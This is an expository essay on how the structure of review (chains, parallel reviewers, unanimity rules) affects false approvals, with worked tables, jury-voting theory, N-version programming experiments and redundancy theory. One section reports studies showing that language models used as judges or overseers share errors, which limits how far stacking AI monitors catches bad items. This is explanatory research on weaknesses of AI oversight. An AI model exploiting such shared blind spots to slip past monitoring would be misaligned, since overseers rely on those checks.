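Abdelkader and colleagues describe intermediate options in which sensors send a few levels of confidence, or stay silent when their evidence is unclear. Human reviewers can similarly give grades or abstain. If the two reviewers each gave one of four grades, with cut-offs at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, their error would fall to 9.7%, which closes nearly half the gap. Tsitsiklis reports that choosing among four or five possible messages sometimes works almost as well as sending all the data.

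Grades from people are harder to combine than readings from sensors, since one reviewer's "probably fine" may be another's "definitely fine". The fusion centre needs estimates of how often each reviewer gives each grade to good and to bad items. Making these estimates takes even more cases with known answers than yes-or-no verdicts require. When such cases are scarce, asking reviewers for their reasons may be more useful than asking for grades.

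## Reviewers who adjust their standards to the structure

Unlike sensors, human reviewers largely set their own cut-offs, and they often know whether someone else will check an item after them. Their approval rates, p1 and p2, may therefore change with the structure.

Sah and Stiglitz allowed for this in a second model, in which each reviewer has a noisy estimate of a project's value and chooses the cut-off that maximises expected profit. In a hierarchy, the two levels maximise their combined expected profit. In a polyarchy, each of two firms maximises its own, and neither can tell a new project from one that the other firm has turned down.

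They show that reviewers are stricter in parallel than in a chain, assuming that both levels of the chain use the same cut-off. This is partly because reviewers can infer from their position how likely an item is to be good. In the running example, 90% of items are good. If everyone kept the same approval rates, about 98% of the items that reached the second reviewer in a chain would be good, but only 85% of those that reached each parallel firm would be, because they would include the other firm's rejects. An approval in parallel is also final, while the first reviewer in a chain knows that a colleague will check any item they approve.

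### Does a poor pool still favour a chain?

With fixed approval rates, a larger share of bad items favours serial review. Sah and Stiglitz found that it favours parallel review in an example where reviewers adjust their standards to the structure, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and every error within a certain range is equally likely.

Suppose good items are worth 1, bad ones are worth −1, and a reviewer's estimate can be off by up to 2 in either direction. An item with an estimate above 1 must be good, and one with an estimate below −1 must be bad. Estimates in between are equally likely for good and bad items. A strict reviewer with a cut-off of 1 approves half the good items and no bad ones, while a lenient reviewer with a cut-off of −1 approves every good item and half the bad ones. The table applies Sah and Stiglitz's solution to 1,000 items and gives net value in units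 of the gain from one good item.

| Share of good items | Chain, good / bad approved | Parallel, good / bad approved | Net value, chain | Net value, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% / 0% | 75% / 0% | 125 | 188 |
| 40% | 100% / 25% | 75% / 0% | 250 | 300 |
| 75% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 75% | 688 | 563 |

Parallel review earns more than serial review whenever fewer than half of the items are good. In a poor pool, parallel reviewers are strict enough to avoid all false approvals, and a good item gets two chances to look unmistakably good. Reviewers in a good pool are lenient enough never to reject a good item, and serial review gives them two chances to catch a bad one. When 40% of the items are good, serial review approves more good items and more bad items than parallel review does, which can't happen if reviewers use the same cut-off in both structures.

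Sah and Stiglitz count the example in favour of polyarchy because they expect most ideas to be unprofitable. But the result depends on how the errors are distributed. The next table returns to the bell-curve example, where impressions centre on 1 for good items and −1 for bad ones, but now only a quarter of the items in the pool are good.

| Arrangement | Cut-off | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Net value |
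|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.55 | 67.4% | 6.1% | 123 |
| Chain, same cut-off | 0.55 | 45.4% | 0.4% | 111 |
| Parallel, same cut-off | 0.55 | 89.4% | 11.8% | 135 |
| Chain, best cut-off | −0.18 | 77.5% | 4.2% | 162 |
| Parallel, best cut-off | 0.92 | 78.2% | 5.5% | 155 |

Here adjustment has the opposite effect. Parallel review is better if reviewers keep the cut-off that suits someone working alone, but serial review is better if they adjust their cut-off to the structure. If three-quarters of the items were good, parallel review would be better after adjustment.

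The two examples differ in how often one reviewer can be certain. With evenly spread errors, half of good items look unmistakably good to any given reviewer, so strict parallel reviewers lose fairly little. With bell-curve errors, no impression is conclusive, and reviewers who demanded near-certainty would reject most good items. Neither example therefore seems a safe basis for a general conclusion about poor pools.

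The choice of structure also matters less when reviewers adjust their standards. With a shared cut-off of 0.55, the bell-curve chain's approval rate for good items is 44 percentage points lower than that of parallel review, but with the best cut-offs the gap is less than one point.

However, independent firms would not reach the best parallel cut-off because, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, nobody in a polyarchy maximises total profit. When a firm approves a good project, it counts the whole gain, even if the other firm would have approved it anyway. In the bell-curve example, this leads both firms to set their cut-offs at about 0.72 instead of 0.92, and the net value falls from 155 to 149. A single company with two parallel review teams could avoid this loss by setting the cut-offs itself. If firms labelled the projects they rejected, they could also use one cut-off for new projects and another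 for rejects.

Reviewers may also put less effort into gathering evidence when someone else will check the item, but Sah and Stiglitz could not establish in general which structure leads to more accurate evidence.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied similar reasoning to juries and concluded that requiring unanimity could lead juries to convict more innocent people. In their model, all jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and each has private evidence of guilt or innocence that is usually right. The jury convicts if every juror votes to convict and otherwise acquits.

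If conviction counts as approval, a guilty defendant is a good item and an innocent one is a bad item. A unanimous jury is a form of serial review, and convicting an innocent person is a false approval. The conclusion is surprising because the usual reason for giving every reviewer a veto is to prevent false approvals.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol review an item from the running example, and approval must be unanimous. Each sees favourable evidence for 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones. Carol's evidence is unfavourable. If Ann or Bob rejects the item, it fails whatever Carol does, so her vote matters only if they both approve. If they vote according to their evidence, their approvals mean that both saw favourable evidence. Among items with two favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, there are 22.8 good items for each bad one. If approving a bad item does nine times as much harm as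 approving a good item does good, Carol should approve the item despite her own evidence.

But Ann and Bob can reason in the same way, and then their approvals tell Carol less. Let v be the probability that a reviewer approves an item despite unfavourable evidence. Each reviewer's approval rates rise to p1 + (1 − p1)v for good items and p2 + (1 − p2)v for bad ones. Reviewers have no reason to change v further when

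[(p1 + (1 − p1)v) / (p2 + (1 − p2)v)]ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) = β

The first factor is the evidence from the other n − 1 approvals, and the second is the reviewer's own unfavourable evidence. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. With β = 1, v is 15% for three reviewers and 76% for twelve. In the table, "strategic" reviewers vote this way and "honest" reviewers follow their own evidence. Net value is for 900 good items and 100 bad ones, before review costs.

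| Rule | Voting | Good items approved | Bad items approved | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Honest | 72.9% | 0.8% | 649 |
| 3 of 3 | Strategic | 76.7% | 3.4% | 660 |
| 2 of 3 | Honest | 97.2% | 10.4% | 781 |
| 12 of 12 | Honest | 28.2% | Almost 0% | 254 |
| 12 of 12 | Strategic | 74.7% | 7.7% | 603 |
| 7 of 12 | Honest | 99.9% | 0.4% | 896 |

With twelve strategic reviewers, requiring unanimity approves about twenty times as many bad items as majority rule and rejects far more good ones. With three strategic reviewers, however, unanimity approves fewer bad items than the two-of-three rule.

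Adding reviewers with veto power can increase false approvals. In this example, two reviewers would vote honestly and approve 4% of bad items. The rate falls to 3.4% with three strategic reviewers, but rises to 4.7% with four and 5.6% with five. As the group grows, the false approval rate approaches 9.3% and the share of good items rejected approaches 26%.

Real evidence usually comes in degrees, not just as favourable or unfavourable. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, let each juror form a graded impression and choose a cut-off for voting to convict. They found that as the jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, except unanimity.

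Strategic voting can help a group that requires unanimity, even though it leads to more false approvals. In the table, it raises the value of the twelve-person unanimous group from 254 to 603, because honest reviewers would reject most good items. Duggan and Martinelli combine their result with one by McLennan to show that when jurors have the same aims, the equilibrium is the best they can do under the given rule if they all use the same strategy. The unanimity rule is too strict, and strategic voting only partly makes up for this.

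### Mistrials and discussion

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real juries that they left out, mistrials and communication between jurors. It shows that with either one, honest voting can be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

In the United States, a single vote to acquit usually does not acquit the defendant. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, reports that 49 states require unanimity for both conviction and acquittal in serious criminal cases, with Oregon apparently the only exception. If jurors can't agree, the result is a mistrial, and the prosecution may retry the case.

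This gives a juror a second situation to consider. A vote to acquit turns a conviction into a mistrial if everyone else votes to convict, but it turns a mistrial into an acquittal if everyone else votes to acquit. A juror with evidence of innocence has reason to think the second situation more likely, and because they should vote to acquit in that situation, they have a reason to follow their evidence.

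Mistrials often don't lead to a new jury trial, though. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) cites an estimate that prosecutors retry 32% of deadlocked cases before a new jury, while another 32% end in plea agreements and 22% in dismissal. Many organisations have no equivalent of a mistrial. If one department's veto ends a project, the others cannot send it to a new panel, and the original argument applies. An organisation could create an equivalent by sending items to new reviewers when the first ones disagree.

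Discussion could remove the problem more directly. In the running example, the three reviewers could take a straw vote first. If they have the same aims, they have no reason to mislead each other, so they would all learn whether at least two of them had favourable evidence and could vote accordingly. A unanimous rule would then give the same results as the two-of-three rule.

Duggan and Martinelli accept that one straw vote is enough when evidence is simply favourable or unfavourable, but argue that it can't convey finer differences in jurors' impressions. Reviewers who want different things may also hide what they know. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), a profile of his work, Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

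### Evidence from experiments and juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence. They varied whether the equivalent of conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting.

Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of conviction even when their private evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the prediction about verdicts. The theory can predict this result for groups of three, as in the table above, so the larger groups are a harder test of it.

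The prediction may fail partly because it requires every reviewer to adjust by the right amount, while under unanimity a single exception can block approval. If eleven of the twelve strategic reviewers in the example approved items at the equilibrium rate and the twelfth always followed their own evidence, false approvals would fall from 7.7% to 1.9%. For the cases without deliberation, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people tend towards the better choice but sometimes make mistakes.

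Davenport and Winet suggest that people also respond to the threshold because they dislike leaving the group without a decision. A juror who can complete a conviction would then be more likely to vote for it. They studied 1,960 criminal juries in Louisiana from 2011 to 2016, when ten of the twelve jurors had to agree on a verdict. Exactly ten jurors voted to convict in 17% of cases, but the jury finished with nine votes to convict in fewer than 1%. The gap could also arise because juries keep talking when they have nine votes and can stop once they have ten.

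Their laboratory experiments support the first explanation. Participants were more likely to vote to punish someone for selfish behaviour when their vote could decide the outcome, even when they had the same information about how others had voted. In a larger experiment with 1,633 participants, those with a deciding vote also judged the person more deserving of punishment. A deciding vote had no such effect on votes to acquit. The participants' approval rates depended on the structure even though they were not making the inference in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

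### Which results survive adjustment

The formula for the best approval threshold still holds when reviewers adjust their standards, provided they are equally able, make independent errors, have the same aims and see evidence that is simply favourable or unfavourable. With a threshold of k, a reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others approve. Reviewers should therefore follow their own evidence if an item with k favourable impressions is worth approving and one with k − 1 is not. The same two conditions make k the best threshold, so reviewers have no reason to vote against their evidence if the organisation has chosen that threshold.

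The case for unanimity when harm is extreme still holds, for the same reason. In the running example with three reviewers, unanimity is the best rule if a bad item does between about 23 and 820 times as much harm as a good item does good. In that range, Carol should reject an item when her evidence is unfavourable, even if she knows Ann and Bob have approved it.

In their article on committees, Sah and Stiglitz made the broader claim that strategic reviewers would keep the same error rates under any threshold if they were right more than half the time about both good and bad items. But they compared following the evidence only with doing the opposite. They excluded approving regardless of the evidence, because an organisation that wanted a reviewer to do this would do better to remove the reviewer and change the threshold. An individual reviewer can't make those changes, and Feddersen and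 Pesendorfer's jurors respond to a rule that is too strict by approving regardless of the evidence.

Parallel review approves more good items and more bad ones than a chain does if reviewers use the same cut-off in both, but neither is certain if they adjust their cut-offs to the structure. An organisation that adds a veto should therefore measure its reviewers' approval rates again instead of multiplying the old ones. If reviewers share its aims, it should also tell them where they are in the process, because a chain usually works better when its members know they are in one.

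## Errors that reviewers share

A second reviewer can improve on the first only by judging some items differently. If both make the same mistakes, the second review adds cost without improving accuracy.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that reviewers share mistakes. In the running example, where reviewers approve 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones, two reviewers with independent errors agree on about 81% of items. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on about 90%. But two reviewers who each err independently on 5% of items would also agree on about 90%. To tell these cases apart, the organisation must compare the reviewers' verdicts separately for known good items and known bad items.

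### How correlation changes the approval rates

Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on items of the same true quality. If each approves such items with probability p, then

r = (P(both approve) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is how much more often both approve than independent reviewers would. The denominator is the largest value this excess can take, because both reviewers cannot approve more often than one of them does. Rearranging gives the approval probability for a chain of two:

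p² + r p(1 − p)

The same formula applies if the second reviewer copies the first on a random share r of the items and judges the rest independently, since both reviewers then approve with probability r p + (1 − r)p². For parallel review, the approval probability becomes p(2 − p) − r p(1 − p).

| Correlation r | Chain, good items approved | Chain, bad items approved | Parallel, good items approved | Parallel, bad items approved |
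|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4% | 99% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 83.3% | 8% | 96.8% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 12% | 94.5% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, the false approval and false rejection rates of both structures move closer to those of a single reviewer. At r = 0.5, the serial chain approves three times as many bad items as it would with independent reviewers, but it also rejects fewer good ones.

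If r is the same for good and bad items, it doesn't change which structure is better. Reviewers disagree less often, by the same factor for both kinds of item, so the chain still beats parallel review once a bad item does more than about 5.06 times as much harm as a good item does good. However, the second review costs as much as before and changes fewer outcomes. If each review costs one-twentieth of the gain from a good item, a second veto becomes worthwhile when a bad item's harm exceeds about 10.3 times that gain, instead of 7.7 times.

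A veto works worst when reviewers share blind spots for bad items but reject good ones for unrelated reasons. With r = 0.5 on bad items and 0 on good ones, the second reviewer in the chain still rejects 81 good items but stops only 8 bad ones, instead of the 16 they would stop if errors on bad items were independent. Even if reviews are free, the second review is then worthwhile only if the harm from approving a bad item is more than about 10 times the gain from approving a good one.

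Correlation matters most when errors are rare. If two reviewers each approve one bad item in 10,000 and err independently, both approve one in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises this to about one in a million.

For reviewers who approve bad items at different rates, u and v, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

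uv + r √(u(1 − u) v(1 − v))

If a lenient reviewer approves 10% of bad items and a strict one approves 5%, then 0.5% of bad items pass both reviews when the reviewers' errors are independent. That rises to 5% if the lenient reviewer approves every bad item that the strict one approves. The correlation between their errors, r, is then only 0.69, so a correlation well below 1 can still mean that the lenient reviewer catches none of the strict one's false approvals.

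Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more reviewers, even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three reviewers from the running example have r = 0.5 for every pair. They might all approve the same 12% of bad items, with each approving another 8% that the other two reject. Or all three might approve only 4%, with each pair approving another 8% that the third rejects. A chain of three approves 12% of bad items in the first case and 4% in the second. A two-of-three rule approves 12% in the first case and 28% in the second, which is worse than a single reviewer's 20%.

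### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers' errors can be correlated simply because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the bad items are obvious and every reviewer rejects them, while each reviewer approves 40% of the rest. A single reviewer then approves 20% of bad items overall. If two reviewers judge each hard item independently, both approve 8% of bad items, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation between their errors is 0.25. Adding similar reviewers won't remove this correlation, but adding one who uses a different method might, because the items that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

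Reviewers may also rely on the same evidence. If three engineers read the same test report and the test used a faulty sensor, all three may approve the part, however carefully they read. Layers of managers have this problem when they work from the same engineering data, as in NASA's launch reviews. An organisation can often fix it by running a second test instead of having another person review the first.

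Errors that come from shared training are harder to prevent. Reviewers who learned from the same textbooks may have the same misconceptions. An organisation can recruit from different fields or schools, but it can't be sure that people with different backgrounds will make different mistakes.

The easiest cause of shared errors to remove is letting reviewers see earlier verdicts. A reviewer who copies a colleague on half the items creates a correlation of 0.5, and people who see an AI system's recommendation first may do something similar. Blind review prevents this by having reviewers record their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's. When reviewers work in sequence, hiding the first verdict isn't enough, because the second reviewer knows that the first must have approved the item. The organisation can send the item to both at once, or mix some rejected items into the second reviewer's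 pile. Reviewers can still know that they are in a chain, and adjust their cut-offs accordingly, without knowing how anyone voted. They can also discuss their reasons after recording their first verdicts.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between language models in which questions they answered correctly, and treated this as support for using other models' accuracy as a rough measure of difficulty. Shared training could also produce such correlations, so the figures alone don't establish the cause. An organisation that wants to know why its reviewers' errors are correlated has to change one thing at a time, for example by comparing blind and open review of similar items.

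### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The versions correspond to reviewers, and the inputs to the items they review. Supporters hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

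In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs before the researchers ran it on a million randomly generated ones. The programs failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

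The programs were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs per million. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40 inputs per million on average. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been at most about 1.5. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, instead of several hundred.

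Shared teachers or a shared workplace can't explain the result, because all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none. Many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six versions, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults can't test independence, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification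 prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A NASA-led study of 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The excess of shared failures seems to have been smaller in this study. Its rounded figures imply that a vote of three versions failed roughly twice as often as it would have if errors were independent.

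The critics were right that the 1986 experiment was narrow, with students writing one short program. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. But the advocates' claims of very high reliability depended on independence, which the advocates had not tested. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on voting for systems such as airliners, where the standard was at most one failure in a billion hours and even a slight correlation would matter. They didn't conclude that voting was useless.

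#### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In the most common mistake, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

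Versions written in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very poor version accounted for more than half of all individual failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Similarly, two good reviewers can outvote an unusually bad one even when reviewers share many of their other errors.

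### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with one-third if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

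This measure leaves out every question that either model answers correctly, so it is a poor guide to how often a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. It is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, since two reviewers who are both wrong must agree. The random baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more plausible than others. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models can give the same right answer and appear to share an error, which would make better models look more alike.

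*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer from the chance that both are wrong when at least one is. Only the second matters for approvals. For bad items in the running example, it is 11% if errors are independent and 43% if they are correlated at r = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which compares the models' observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

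CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. For two reviewers who give only yes-or-no verdicts and have the same error rate, it equals r. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher among more accurate models. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. But the study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why more accurate models make more similar errors.

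The correlation between reviewers' errors can also rise while shared errors become less common. Suppose two reviewers improve so that each approves 5% of bad items instead of 20%, while r rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of bad items that both approve falls from 10.4% to 3.1%. But when one reviewer approves a bad item, the chance that the other does too rises from 52% to 62%, so a second review catches a smaller share of the first reviewer's false approvals.

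#### Measurements from 2026

Several newer studies report error correlations directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models. Chen's figures come from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

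| Study | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Accepting false claims | 0.25 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Shopping labels | 0.36 |
| Chen | Exam-style questions | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates | 0.59 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 0.77 |

The last two figures describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for yes-or-no verdicts. Only Gorbett and colleagues measured errors on false claims alone, which corresponds to r for bad items. Still, correlations of 0.25 to 0.46 are high enough to matter. At 0.4, a chain of two reviewers from the running example would approve 10.4% of bad items, more than half as many as a single reviewer.

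The newer models in Chen's study don't have noticeably lower correlations than the older ones in Kohli's, but the tasks differ too much to reveal a trend. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For five programs from the same model, the share was 24%. Failures appeared to coincide more on edge cases such as maximum input sizes, but the researchers' score also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests.

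Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted just over 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the shared failures could be errors in the answer key. But the result suggests that average correlations can underestimate how often a whole chain of models will fail.

#### Choosing models from different families

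*Shared Item-Level Error* found, as Li and Hai did, that repeated answers from one model are nearly redundant, with an error correlation of 0.91. Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, but in Chen's study the gap was at most 0.07. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families.

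Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, suggested that models trained mainly on texts from different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones, would share fewer defects. That is plausible, but in Kohli's results, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two whose errors correlated most with those of the rest.

Lowering the correlation between reviewers' errors may not reduce false approvals much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. False approvals also depend on each reviewer's own error rate, so a more accurate second reviewer can be better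 than a less similar one.

#### Effective votes and comparisons with people

Kohli uses correlations to calculate a number of *effective votes*, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of reviewers and r is their average correlation. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. This number measures how much an average of the votes would vary, not how many bad items would pass under a particular rule. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) illustrates the difference. Replacing one of seven AI judges with another kind of check changed no decisions when at least five judges agreed, but raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 splits.

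Kohli estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes as the panel of models. This comparison favours people, because the study defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, well below the 0.77 it found for models. Forecasts can be checked against events, but the 0.77 comes from only three older models.

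#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They present models with a claim, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and separately with its opposite. Exactly one of the two is true, so two models that accept both must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. On three sets of questions, this check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims on which models agreed were false, while the true share was 8% to 37%. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

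## Redundancy theory and Heimann's account of NASA

Engineers add spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. Some political scientists have argued that governments should have backup agencies and officials for the same reason. But a spare part protects against only one kind of failure, and which kind depends on how the parts are connected.

### Relays that fail in two ways

A relay is a switch that opens or closes in response to an electrical signal. It can fail to close when it should, leaving the current off, or fail to open when it should, leaving the current on. If a closed relay stands for an approval, failing to close is a false rejection and failing to open is a false approval.

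Shannon (1938) set out the logic of relay circuits. An open contact in series with anything gives an open circuit, and a closed contact in parallel with anything gives a closed one. Two relays in series protect against one that sticks closed, because the other can still break the circuit. Two in parallel protect against one that sticks open, but each arrangement makes the opposite failure more likely.

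Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that combining series and parallel arrangements can reduce both kinds of failure. Suppose each relay has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, independently of the others. The fourth row of the table shows two pairs of relays connected in parallel, with the relays within each pair in series, so current flows when both relays in at least one pair are closed.

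| Arrangement | Fails to close | Fails to open |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 10% | 10% |
| Two in series | 19% | 1% |
| Two in parallel | 1% | 19% |
| Two series pairs in parallel (4 relays) | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| The same, with a copy of that circuit in place of each relay (16 relays) | 0.5% | 0.08% |

A designer can make both failures as rare as desired by repeating the last step. But this pattern helps only if a relay closes more than about 62% of the time when it should and less than that when it should not. Relays that don't meet this condition need a different pattern, and Moore and Shannon proved that one always exists.

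A 1967 paper by F. B. Moore and J. B. White, listed by NASA's Office of Logic Design, describes these arrangements in the control system of the Saturn V rocket, which had relays and other small components in series, in parallel and in groups of four. A review panel can get a similar benefit with fewer members because someone can count their votes. Three people with the error rates in the table, deciding by majority, would make each kind of mistake 2.8% of the time. The two rates add up to 5.6%, the same total as for the four relays.

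### Landau's case for overlap in government

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied this kind of reasoning to public administration, in an article that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes at length. Landau argued against the belief that a well-run government has no duplication or overlap. He relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that enough redundancy can make a system far more reliable than its parts. He stressed that this improvement could be cheap. If each agency fails 10% of the time and they fail independently, two agencies both fail 1% of the time and three all fail 0.1% of the time. Each new agency divides the failure rate by ten but costs only about as much as the last.

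Streamlined organisations lack this protection. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. The whole process works only 36.6% of the time. Giving every step an equally good, independent backup would raise that figure to 99% but double the number of units.

Overlap between suppliers provides a backup, and it can also expose mistakes that a lone supplier would not notice or admit. According to Acquisition Talk, the US Department of Defense was paying over $400 million per launch on average before SpaceX's Falcon 9 showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

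Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, used the argument to attack efficiency, which they thought made organisations unable to tolerate errors. One of their examples is Chrysler, which stopped keeping an inventory of parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

In all these cases, the danger is that something doesn't get done, or that nobody notices it could be done better. A backup that can act on its own works well against inaction, but it also gives an organisation another chance to act wrongly.

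### Bendor's transit cases

Jonathan Bendor tested the case for overlap in *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a study of three American urban areas. He expected overlapping services to be more reliable and competing planners to search harder for alternatives.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate organisations ran the buses and the trains. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical problems and labour disputes, but the two together were more reliable than either alone. That is almost bound to be true of services that can replace each other. It is more informative that failures in one did not impair the other. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* reports that after the 1989 earthquake, other bridges substituted for the Bay Bridge and many commuters switched to the rail tube under the bay, which had "huge and underused capacity". An efficiency drive might well have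 treated that capacity as waste.

Washington had a single operator, but its service was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because the designers had chosen conservative technology. Reliable components can therefore reduce the need for spares. However, the operator's managers were preoccupied with finishing the rail system and neglected the buses for several years. Cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway saved several million dollars a year, but Bendor found no clear evidence that merging the organisations had saved money.

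In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two agencies promoted rival plans for a transit system. The state legislature had more time to consider the choice, and none of the participants had imagined the final design at the start. The dispute also became too personal, a problem Bendor thought rules of due process could reduce.

Three cases with such different histories can't isolate the effect of duplication, but they show that the usual preference for a single, integrated agency rested on little evidence. They are less informative about organisations that might approve something dangerous, because a transit service fails mainly by not running.

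### Heimann's two kinds of failure

A space agency can err by postponing a launch that would have been safe or by launching when it should have waited. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and used it to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Heimann calls the two errors Type I and Type II. The numbering in this field can differ from Sah and Stiglitz's. In *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Best*, Bendor and Kumar (2005) call approving a bad drug a Type I error and rejecting a good one a Type II error.

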